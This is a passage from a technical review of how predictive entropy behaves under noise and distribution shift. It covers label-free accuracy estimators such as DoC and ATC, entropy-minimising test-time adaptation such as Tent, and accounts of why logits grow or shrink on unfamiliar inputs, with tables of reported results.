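Averaged over car and factory noise, the simple rule reduced word errors by a relative 1.7% compared with a single network that received all three descriptions. Using only the network with the lowest entropy in each frame reduced them by 6.7%, and the stricter rule reduced them by 10.5%. The baseline network's average entropy rose each time the SNR fell.

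An earlier report on the same recogniser, Misra, Bourlard and Tyagi (2002), in *Entropy-based multi-stream combination*, contains a case where it did not. These are the results in factory noise with acoustic features that are less robust to noise, with entropy converted from bits to nats:

| | Clean | 18 dB | 12 dB | 6 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 8.1% | 13.9% | 19.2% | 33.9% | 67.7% |
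| Average entropy | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

As the SNR dropped from 6 to 0 dB, the error rate doubled but average entropy fell. Anyone estimating the SNR from average entropy would mistake speech at 0 dB for speech at about 12 dB.

The fall in entropy also made it a poor guide for weighting the networks. At 0 dB, the network with the lowest average entropy, 0.62 nats, had a word error rate of 69.1%, while the most accurate network had an average entropy of 1.12 nats and an error rate of 55.8%. Choosing the lowest-entropy network in each frame gave an error rate of 69.3%, which was worse than the baseline and far worse than using the most accurate network alone. With the more robust features of the 2003 paper, entropy in the same noise kept rising as the signal-to-noise ratio fell to 0 dB.

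### Estimating accuracy without labels

An engineer may care more about the network's accuracy than about the noise level. The simplest estimate of accuracy is average confidence (AC), the mean confidence on the new inputs. It equals the accuracy if the network is well calibrated on those inputs, but distribution shift usually makes networks overconfident.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the change in confidence instead. Their difference of confidences (DoC) is the mean confidence on the original data minus the mean confidence on the new data. In its simplest form, the method subtracts this difference from the known accuracy on the original data:

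$$\hat{A}_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{clean}} - (C_{\text{clean}} - C_{\text{new}})$$

The difference of average entropy (DoE) uses mean entropy where DoC uses mean confidence. DoE is measured in nats, so converting it into a change in accuracy requires a regression fitted on labelled examples of other shifts. The main version of DoC also uses a regression.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC scores each input by the model's confidence or negative entropy, and sets a threshold so that the share of clean held-out inputs scoring above it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of new inputs scoring above the same threshold.

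Suppose we run a two-class network on 100 clean held-out inputs. The logits differ by 4 for 80 of the inputs, and the network classifies 68 of these correctly. The logits differ by 1 for the other 20, and it classifies 12 of these correctly. The accuracy is 80%, and the fitted temperature is 2.31. Among 100 noisy inputs, the logits differ by 4 for half and by 1 for the other half.

| | $T = 1$ | $T = 2.31$ |
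|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, clean | 93% | 80% |
| Mean confidence, noisy (AC estimate) | 86% | 73% |
| DoC estimate | 72% | 73% |
| ATC estimate | 50% | 50% |
| Rise in mean entropy, nats | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Temperature scaling lowers the AC estimate by 13 percentage points. It hardly affects DoC, which already subtracts the overconfidence on clean data. With two classes, it doesn't change ATC, which depends only on how the inputs rank. Scaling also halves the rise in entropy, so a regression fitted before scaling would underestimate the loss of accuracy afterwards.

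The outputs alone don't show which estimate is right. If predictions with each gap are still correct 85% and 60% of the time, accuracy on noisy inputs is 72.5% and DoC is nearly exact. If noise lowers these rates to 65% and 35%, accuracy is 50% and ATC is exact.

### Entropy against confidence

Guillory and colleagues fitted their regressions on corrupted ImageNet photographs and tested them on natural shifts, such as video frames, sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points in predicted accuracy. AC reduced this to 9.2, DoE to 7.5 and DoC to 5.0. The entropy-based DoE was therefore more accurate than AC but less accurate than DoC. Guillory and colleagues attribute DoC's advantage over DoE to its ignoring all probabilities except the largest. On types of corruption not used to fit the regressions,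 AC had an error of 7.6 points and DoC 3.9. All methods did badly on ImageNet-A, where the error was 47.6 points for AC and 38.9 for DoC.

Entropy does better as the score in ATC. These are average errors in percentage points from the experiments by Garg and colleagues, before and after temperature scaling on clean data:

| Data and shift | AC | DoC | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
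| ImageNet, natural | 18.1 → 6.0 | 8.1 → 5.8 | 3.9 → 2.2 | 2.1 → 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 7.9 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 2.6 → 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 16.5 → 11.9 | 13.9 → 11.1 | 4.7 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 23.6 → 13.1 | 14.6 → 10.1 | 5.5 → 4.8 | 4.7 → 4.9 |

The full comparison has 19 settings with more than two classes. Without scaling, ATC had lower error with entropy as its score than with confidence in all 19. Scaling reduced the error of the confidence version in every setting but raised that of the entropy version in six, and the entropy version remained better in only 12. Garg and colleagues write that scaling substantially improved every method, which overstates its benefit for the entropy version. On the one dataset with two classes, where a temperature cannot reorder the inputs, all versions of ATC have the same error.

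The two papers report different effects of temperature scaling on average confidence (AC). In Garg's experiments, scaling cut the error of AC by two thirds on natural ImageNet shifts. In Guillory's, scaling did not help on natural shifts, where only DoC, a variant of DoC, and DoE beat unscaled AC. The networks may explain the difference. Before scaling, the error of AC was about twice as large in Garg's experiments, which left more for scaling to correct.

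### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, even with complete knowledge of the original data and unlimited unlabelled new inputs. In general, a classifier's accuracy depends on how likely each label is for each new input. Unlabelled inputs show which inputs are common but not how their labels have changed, so several accuracies fit the same data unless an assumption about the shift determines the label probabilities.

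Suppose a network flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones at a hospital where half the patients are ill. At a second hospital it flags 24% of patients. The illness may be rarer there. If 20% of the patients are ill and the network flags ill and healthy patients at the same rates as before, it flags 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% of them, and 12% of its answers are wrong. Another explanation is covariate shift, in which flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to be ill as they were at the first hospital, and 16% of the answers are wrong. The unlabelled results are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only those results gives the same error estimate for both and can't be right in both.

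Recent papers therefore state their assumptions. For example, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) is limited from the start to covariate shift, an assumption that added noise meets only approximately.

ATC assumes that the threshold from clean data also fits the new data. This assumption held fairly well for corruptions but less well when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object. In one such test, the entropy version was still wrong by 18.3 points after scaling.

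### Newer comparisons

Mean entropy cannot show whether a network's predictions are spread over many classes or all fall in one, since it is zero in both cases if every prediction is fully confident. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, found that failing networks tend to assign most inputs to a few classes, so they also measured dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions cover the classes. Counting the inputs assigned to each class is enough to measure it, and temperature scaling cannot change these counts.

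The nuclear norm combines confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions are spread across classes. It is the sum of the singular values of a matrix with one row of probabilities per input. After normalisation, a network with ten classes scores 1 if it is certain every time and uses all classes equally, 0.32 if it is certain of the same class for every input, and 0.10 if it always makes a uniform guess. Across 95 corrupted versions of a dataset of bird photographs, average entropy explained 32% of the variation in one network's accuracy, and the nuclear norm explained 99%. For ImageNet networks, the averages were 89% for entropy, 91% for confidence and 98% for the nuclear norm. The method assumes that the true classes are fairly balanced, because a test set that consists mostly of one class also lowers the score. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) develops the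 same approach and notes that many calibration methods fail to keep confidence in line with accuracy under distribution shift.

ATC is less clearly the best estimate on a wider range of data. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) compared several estimates on 23 ImageNet-style datasets. On the standard corruptions, ATC's error was 7.4 points and DoC's was 6.6. On a set of deliberately obscured photographs, AC and ATC were both wrong by 99.9 points, which means the network was almost completely certain and almost always wrong. Estimates that rely on low confidence or high entropy as a sign of error cannot detect such a failure.

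A medical comparison from October 2026 gives entropy a small advantage. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a test on heart images with synthetic shifts, limited to the two rarest classes. The average errors in percentage points were:

| Method | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 15.1 | 12.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| DoC | 14.4 | 11.8 |
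| ATC | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The errors varied by about 5 to 7 points in the first three rows, so the difference between entropy and confidence may be due to chance. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of score. ATC remained the best method in the table, and scaling did not improve it. Fitting a separate temperature for each class reduced the errors more than fitting a single temperature did, to 4.4 points for confidence and 4.2 for entropy.

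### Lowering entropy at test time

Test-time adaptation minimizes entropy instead of using it as a measurement. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) proposed updating a trained network on unlabelled test data to make its predictions less uncertain. They had observed that low-entropy predictions on corrupted CIFAR-100 images were more often correct, and that both entropy and loss rose with the level of corruption. In *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen, Qiao and Peng (2024) found that entropy and error rate on CIFAR-10-C rose together from severity 1 to 5 and fell together as their network adapted.

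Tent works on one batch of inputs at a time:

1. It recomputes the means and variances in the network's normalisation layers from the current batch, replacing those from the training data.
2. It computes the mean entropy of the batch's predictions.
3. It adjusts the scale and shift of each channel in those layers by one gradient step that lowers this entropy. These numbers make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

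A model can trivially minimize its entropy on a single input by giving all the probability to the class it already rates most probable. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by making all inputs in a batch share the same adjustments.

At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, Tent cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics alone reduced it to 17.3%, so entropy minimisation contributed only a small part of the gain. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

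The original explanation was that confident predictions are mostly right, so strengthening them mostly trains the network toward correct answers. Press and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise at severity 3. They removed every image the network had classified correctly, adapted it on the rest, and measured accuracy on separate images. Accuracy still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when they kept all the images. It rose by 7.9 points even when they removed every image whose correct class was among the network's top ten predictions.

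The method can therefore work even when the initial predictions are not correct. Press and colleagues think it works by pulling the network's internal features into tighter clusters. At first, these clusters stay close to the features of the training images, and accuracy rises. After many more steps, they drift away and accuracy falls, although the method is still minimizing entropy.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, measured where the gains occur on CIFAR-10-C. The accuracies in per cent were:

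| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

Tent helped most with noise, raising accuracy by an average of 28 points. It lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, by at most 1.1 points. All six were mild changes, such as slight brightening or fog, which the unadapted network already handled well. EATA, a more selective method, skips redundant inputs and those with an entropy above 0.92 nats. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of that achieved by recomputing the statistics alone, so the filters had removed most of the effect of entropy minimisation.

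### After the entropy has been minimised

Entropy can serve as a warning in a frozen network because nothing adjusts the network to keep entropy low. Test-time adaptation does make such adjustments, so low entropy may mean that the network has recovered from the noise, or only that the updates have made wrong predictions more certain. Regressions and thresholds fitted on the original network also become unreliable. For example, if adaptation raises confidence faster than accuracy, ATC counts too many inputs as correct.

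Entropy and accuracy can diverge widely over long streams of data. Nguyen and colleagues ran Tent, whose updates are designed to reduce uncertainty, through 135 gradually changing corruptions of CIFAR-10 in batches of 32, without resetting it. By the end, its accuracy across all the corruptions was 11.4%, close to chance for ten classes. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no such collapse over 256 batches, but they used a different network and a main batch size of 200. In a shorter stream tested by Nguyen and colleagues, reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 raised Tent's error from 22.5% to 50.3%.

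Engineers could keep a frozen copy of the original network and monitor its entropy instead. Its entropy would still indicate unusual inputs, but not how well the adapted network handles them. Under the heaviest impulse noise in Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, the original network was right 27% of the time and the adapted one 67%.

Press and colleagues estimate accuracy by counting how many predictions change as the network adapts. Many changes suggest that the original network was often wrong. They give more weight to predictions that were confident at first, and convert the weighted count into an accuracy with a curve fitted on labelled data. Over the 23 datasets, their estimates were off by 5.8 points on average, compared with 11.8 for ATC and 26.0 for average confidence.

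## Why entropy rises in some networks and falls in others

Whether entropy keeps rising depends on what heavy noise does to the logits. One line of research predicts that the logits grow until a single class has all the probability, while another predicts that they shrink until the output is a constant, low-confidence guess.

### Logits that grow without limit

A ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network that combines ReLUs with linear layers, such as convolutions, consists of linear pieces. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within region $r$ its logits are

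$$f(x) = V_r x + a_r$$

where the matrix $V_r$ has one row per class and $a_r$ is a list of constants. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input drives the confidence of such a network to 1. The proof has three steps:

1. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ lie on a straight ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left, and since there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one region $r$.
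2. From then on, the lead of class $i$ over class $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot x + (a_i - a_j)$, where $v_i$ is row $i$ of $V_r$.
3. If one class has the largest value of $v_i \cdot x$, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Its probability approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero.

The theorem requires that no $V_r$ has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Ties for the largest value then occur only for a negligible set of inputs, which is why the theorem applies to "almost any" input. A fixed temperature $T$ divides the lead by $T$, but the lead still grows without limit.

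The noise experiments add noise instead of scaling the input, but the points $x + \lambda\varepsilon$ also lie on a ray, so the same steps apply. At large $\lambda$ the term $\lambda\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot\varepsilon$ dominates, so the predicted class depends almost entirely on the noise. Accuracy then falls to chance while entropy falls to zero.

Pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so images cannot grow indefinitely and the theorem does not cover them. Hein and colleagues also measured what happens in practice. They scaled up images of uniform random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, and separately clipped scaled images back to the valid range:

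| Trained on | Mean confidence, test images | Mean confidence, smoothed noise in the valid range | Median scale for 99.9% confidence | Clipped images with confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Clipping did not bring the networks' confidence back down. At a scale of 8.1, it sets about 88% of the pixel values to full brightness, producing valid images that look nothing like photographs. By contrast, every network was less confident on smoothed noise than on the test images.

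*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks that predict a patient's future disease score, with time as one of the inputs. In its experiments, predictions reached their limiting distribution within a few years beyond the observed visits, which suggests that the limit can matter at realistic distances.

### Drift towards a constant guess

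Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found the opposite tendency in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less like the training data, outputs moved towards the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored. With cross-entropy loss, this output matches the class frequencies in the training data. If all classes are equally common, it is uniform and has the maximum entropy. For a disease present in 5% of training images, it assigns a 95% probability to the patient being healthy, and its entropy is only 0.20 nats.

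They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data:

- CIFAR-10, with the CIFAR-10-C corruptions
- 200 classes of ImageNet, with sketches and artistic renditions
- OfficeHome, with product photographs for training and other styles for testing
- two sets of animals and objects from BREEDS, with new subclasses of familiar classes
- skin lesions, with patients from other countries
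- faces labelled by age, with blur
- Amazon reviews, with different reviewers

To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the training data from the test data. Its average probability that a test input came from the test data was the shift score, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly separable. For classifiers, the distance from the constant guess was the average Kullback–Leibler divergence

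$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\ln\frac{p_{ik}}{\pi_k}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for input $i$ and $\pi_k$ is the frequency of that class in training. If all classes are equally common, $D$ is again $\ln K$ minus the mean entropy, so on CIFAR-10 a plot of this distance is an entropy curve turned upside down.

The distance fell as the shift score rose, for image and text networks and for three losses. The evidence from reviews is weaker because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified. Wrong predictions tend to be less confident, so this selection probably moved the average towards the constant guess.

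Kang and colleagues traced the drift toward a constant guess to the network's features, the intermediate values that each layer passes on. In the later layers, the features of rotated digits and noisy photographs became smaller when multiplied by the weights, because the weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions and features from unfamiliar inputs lie less in those directions. Once the features are small, the output depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the features at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced nearly the same constant guess. Features also shrank when a larger network trained on ImageNet was given sketches and renditions.

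Their theory covers simplified two-class networks. Very deep and wide ReLU networks without biases learn weight matrices that respond almost entirely to a single direction, so features outside that direction nearly vanish. For networks with one final bias, they showed that this bias depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It approximates the constant guess if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

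Some unfamiliar inputs had the opposite effect. Adversarial digits, which are altered to mislead the network, produced larger features than ordinary digits and outputs further from the constant guess. Impulse noise did the same in the network that estimates age from faces, but blur did not. That network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, so Kang and colleagues suggest it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

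### The two accounts in numbers

Suppose a clean input has logits 4, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. In a network whose logits grow with noise, let each unit of noise add 0, 4 and 1 to them. In a network whose logits shrink with noise, let noise of intensity $\lambda$ divide the part that depends on the input by $1 + \lambda$ and leave the biases unchanged.

With balanced classes, the biases are all zero. In the unbalanced case, the second class makes up 90% of the training data and the others 5% each, so the biases are 0, 2.89 and 0, and the other part of the clean logits is 4, −2.89 and 0. Entropies in nats are:

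| $\lambda$ | Growing logits | Shrinking, balanced | Shrinking, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Limit | 0 | 1.10 | 0.39 |

When logits grow with input noise, entropy rises as the wrong class's logit approaches the correct class's, peaks near the point where the two are equal, and falls as the wrong class's logit exceeds the other by a widening margin. An initial rise in entropy is therefore compatible with Hein and colleagues' theorem.

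Shrinking logits can also make entropy rise and then fall if the classes are unbalanced, because the constant guess has low entropy. A falling curve alone therefore does not identify the cause. With balanced classes, shrinkage acts like a higher temperature, which does not change accuracy, so if accuracy drops, noise must also be changing the relative sizes of the logits.

### Temperature and the scale of the input

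For any positive number $c$, applying a ReLU to $cz$ gives $c$ times its value at $z$. Linear layers without biases have the same property, so in a ReLU network without biases $f(cx) = c f(x)$. Setting $c = 1/T$ gives

$$\frac{f(x)}{T} = f\!\left(\frac{x}{T}\right)$$

Dividing the logits by 2 therefore has the same effect as halving every input value. On a plot of entropy against input scale, a temperature of 2 moves every point to twice its original scale. Entropy is still at its maximum for an input of zero, and it still approaches zero as the input scale grows without bound if a single class has the largest logit.

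With added noise, the equation becomes

$$\frac{f(x + \lambda\varepsilon)}{T} = f\!\left(\frac{x}{T} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\,\varepsilon\right)$$

Temperature reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the SNR does not change. Treating the effect of temperature as a stretch of the entropy curve along the noise axis is exact for pure noise and a good approximation when the noise is much stronger than the signal. It is not a good approximation when there is little or no noise, because temperature also changes the entropy of the clean input.

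Biases break the equality, because dividing the logits by $T$ also divides the biases. If the logits grow, the biases eventually become negligible and the entropy still falls to zero. In the example with growing logits, setting $T = 2$ raises the entropy at $\lambda = 2$ from 0.11 to 0.52 nats, but the entropy at $\lambda = 4$ is still only 0.03 nats.

If the logits shrink towards the biases as noise increases, the predicted distribution approaches the softmax of the biases divided by $T$. This distribution is uniform at every temperature if the biases are equal, but otherwise temperature can change the final entropy. For example, if the biases give two classes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 at $T = 1$, the final entropy rises from 0.20 nats at $T = 1$ to 0.48 nats at $T = 2$.

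### Loud waveforms and bounded photographs

The same property helps to reconcile the two accounts. In a ReLU network without biases, the logits are the length of the input multiplied by the network's response to an input of length 1 in the same direction:

$$f(x) = \lVert x\rVert\, f\!\left(\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns the first factor, length, which can grow without limit. Kang and colleagues' theory limits inputs to a length of at most 1 and concerns the second factor, the response, which is often small for unfamiliar directions. Noise can both increase the length and weaken the response, and the logits grow only if the length increases faster than the response weakens. This suggests that entropy should be more likely to start falling when noise makes the input much larger, a hypothesis neither group tested.

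The speaker networks of Denoodt and Oramas are a plausible case of logit growth. At the reference speech level used earlier, Gaussian noise with $\lambda = 1$ makes the waveform about 20 times as large as the clean one, so the logits would grow unless the response per unit length fell by the same factor. Speckle noise with $\lambda = 1$ makes the waveform only about 1.4 times as large, so logit growth is a much weaker explanation for the plateau under speckle noise.

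An experimenter could easily test this by turning each noisy clip down to its original loudness before classifying it, which leaves the SNR unchanged. If entropy then keeps rising, the size of the waveform was the cause. In a network without biases, turning a clip down by a factor of 20 is the same as setting $T = 20$, far above the temperatures of 1 to 2 that are common for image networks.

Bounded pixel values make networks more likely to drift towards a constant guess on noisy photographs, but the results conflict. Kang and colleagues found that adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs brought outputs closer to a uniform guess, whereas Denoodt and Oramas's plain network became confident and wrong on the same dataset. The two groups used different networks, and neither tried the other's noise settings, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

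Even where confidence falls, it may not fall far. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.825 on smoothed noise. With ten classes, its mean entropy was therefore at most 0.85 nats, about 37% of the maximum.

Training can also change how entropy responds to noise. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images in five steps. In one network, total uncertainty rose from 0.04 to 2.28, close to the maximum entropy for ten classes. In another, trained with the paper's regularisation to keep this uncertainty low on shifted images, it reached only 1.14. Both networks had access to a second set of unrelated images during training, so the results do not show how an ordinary classifier behaves.

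### Normalisation

The speaker networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. At test time both are normally fixed numbers from the training data, so the layer is linear and Hein and colleagues' theorem still applies. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, also note that batch normalisation does not necessarily bound the logits of distant inputs.

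Tent instead recomputes the batch normalization statistics from each test batch. If every input in a batch becomes ten times as large, so do the standard deviations after the first linear layer, and dividing by them cancels the increase. Entropy curves from networks with fixed statistics are therefore not directly comparable to those from networks that recompute them.

Layer normalisation rescales the features of each input separately, so it keeps the logits bounded however large the input is. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a bound for infinitely wide networks after training in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They also tested small networks on sine, straight-line and quadratic curves. Outside the training range, ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line, while those with a single normalisation layer levelled off, wherever that layer was.

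These were regression networks, and a classifier can still be overconfident when its logits are bounded. With two classes, logits that level off 10 apart give a confidence of 99.995%. Normalisation does not seem to cause or prevent the shrinkage. Kang and colleagues trained networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither, and features shrank similarly in all three.

Replacing the ReLU with a smoother function may not stop the growth. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested a network with GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but the output of the whole network diverged on both sides.

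### Collapse onto one class

Both accounts can produce the collapse onto a few classes that Deng and colleagues found in failing networks. If the features vanish, the network always predicts the class with the largest bias, even if that bias is only slightly larger than the others. The entropy of these predictions is close to its maximum if the classes are balanced. Distinguishing this from a confident collapse therefore requires measuring the entropy as well as counting the predicted classes.

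*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a related result for tabular foundation models, which classify a row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows. If an input is so unusual that the model weights all the labelled rows almost equally, the output is the same for every such input. Accuracy then equals the share of the new data that belongs to the predicted class. A constant output can have high or low entropy, so this result alone does not determine the entropy at the highest noise levels.

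The speaker networks may have collapsed to confidently predicting one speaker. In heavy hiss, each of the 128 positions in a clip receives a fresh sample of the same kind of noise, so the logits averaged over positions should be close to the network's typical response to hiss, which is the same for every clip. The network would then predict the same speaker for most clips, by a margin that grows with $\lambda$.

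Networks trained from different seeds would probably favour different speakers. This would explain why the ten-network ensemble's entropy levelled off near the value expected when confident members disagree. Counting how often each network predicts each speaker would test this hypothesis.

### Remedies inside the network

A Bayesian last layer treats the weights of the final layer as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, fitted a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to these weights after training. With two classes and features $\phi$, the logit becomes approximately

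$$z = \frac{\mu\cdot\phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}$$

For large features, the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to their length, so $z$ stays bounded and confidence stays below 1. The top class does not change. The proof covers only two classes, but they also tested networks with more. On noise images scaled by 2,000, mean confidence in per cent was:

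| Trained on | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | 98.7 | 98.4 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 5.9 |

Temperature scaling made almost no difference, as the theorem predicts. The Bayesian layer worked well on three datasets but failed on MNIST. A version covering all layers reduced confidence on MNIST to 55.6%, but it required more computation. Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images to choose how uncertain the weights should be, which may have helped the method on this test.

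Rashid and colleagues instead add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with positive weights, plus a bias. Squares grow faster than the features, so the extra class has the largest logit when the features are large enough. They trained this class on 300,000 unrelated images.

They then set a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. For CIFAR-10 and noise scaled by 10,000, the standard network wrongly accepted all the noise images, and theirs accepted none. On more realistic unfamiliar images, the standard network had an error rate of 51.1%, compared with 6.0% for theirs. A network with a simpler extra class, without the squares, had an error rate of 5.7%, so the squares helped only with extremely distant inputs.

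An extra class also changes how a user should read entropy. When the extra class receives almost all the probability, predictive entropy is close to zero even though the network has classified the input as unfamiliar. The user can then identify the input as unfamiliar from the probability of the extra class. If noise shrinks the features, their squares shrink even faster, so the guarantee for distant inputs does not help, and whether the extra class receives the highest probability depends on its bias and training.
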